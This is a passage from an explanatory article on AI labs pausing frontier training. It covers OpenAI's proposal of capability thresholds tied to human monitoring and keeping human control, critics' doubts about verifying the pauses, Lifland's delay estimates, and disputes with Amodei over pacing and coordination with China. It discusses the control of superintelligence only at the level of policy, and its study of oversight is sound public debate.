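Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", even if researchers learn to align it perfectly, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. They also want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold, the first of which would depend on how well people can monitor the models. They write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. As with the 2015 conditions for gene editing, somebody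 would have to decide when developers had met these limits, but the essay doesn't name anyone.

### Critics of the pauses

Outsiders have to take most of this on trust, because neither company has published records showing how much training it stopped or what it did with the idle chips. The companies also have to trust each other's accounts. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and say that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". They use this to argue for shared standards, but rivals cannot confirm that the pause hurt OpenAI's competitive position.

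Amodei proposes embedding evaluators in AI companies, which he calls the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. But these evaluators have had less access than employees. Amodei also wants the law to require risk reports, though thezvi suspects a reluctant company could game them without much difficulty. Both agree, in Amodei's words, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

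Other critics accept that the pauses were real but think they were far too small. One of them, Eli Lifland of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) how long each measure would delay AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
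|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

In the model, the six-week delay to pre-training postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, mainly because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. The model's estimates are medians with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks it slightly underestimates the effect of the pre-training delay. The estimates for the longer wait also rest on the generous assumption that it applies to every small improvement.

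According to WSOC-TV, Amodei considers six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei is measuring how far the delay sets Anthropic back ($C$ in the inequality), while Lifland is measuring how much later the danger arrives (part of $r$). A pause can hurt the company a lot and still make the world only slightly safer. Lifland's figure leaves out the value of the work done in those six weeks, which would matter a great deal if it prevented the theft of a frontier model. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

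Lifland and Amodei disagree more deeply about how long it will take to make the risk very small. Lifland thinks it would require many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants AI research paused as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than have officials judge whether each model's safeguards are good enough, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle such disputes. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He also wants to coordinate with China, but expects careful work and a moderate slowdown to make the risks very small.

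China's reaction has not been very encouraging. According to Alberto, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's September plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that OpenAI wants an international body that could slow AI development, but the same governments would have to agree to it.

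thezvi has asked Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every company and country took part. If he would, his objection is only that others won't join, and better verification could answer it. If he wouldn't, he owes his critics a stronger argument that Anthropic can build such systems safely. Altman has been plainer about where OpenAI stands. "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'," he wrote in September, a few days before his company's broadest pause.
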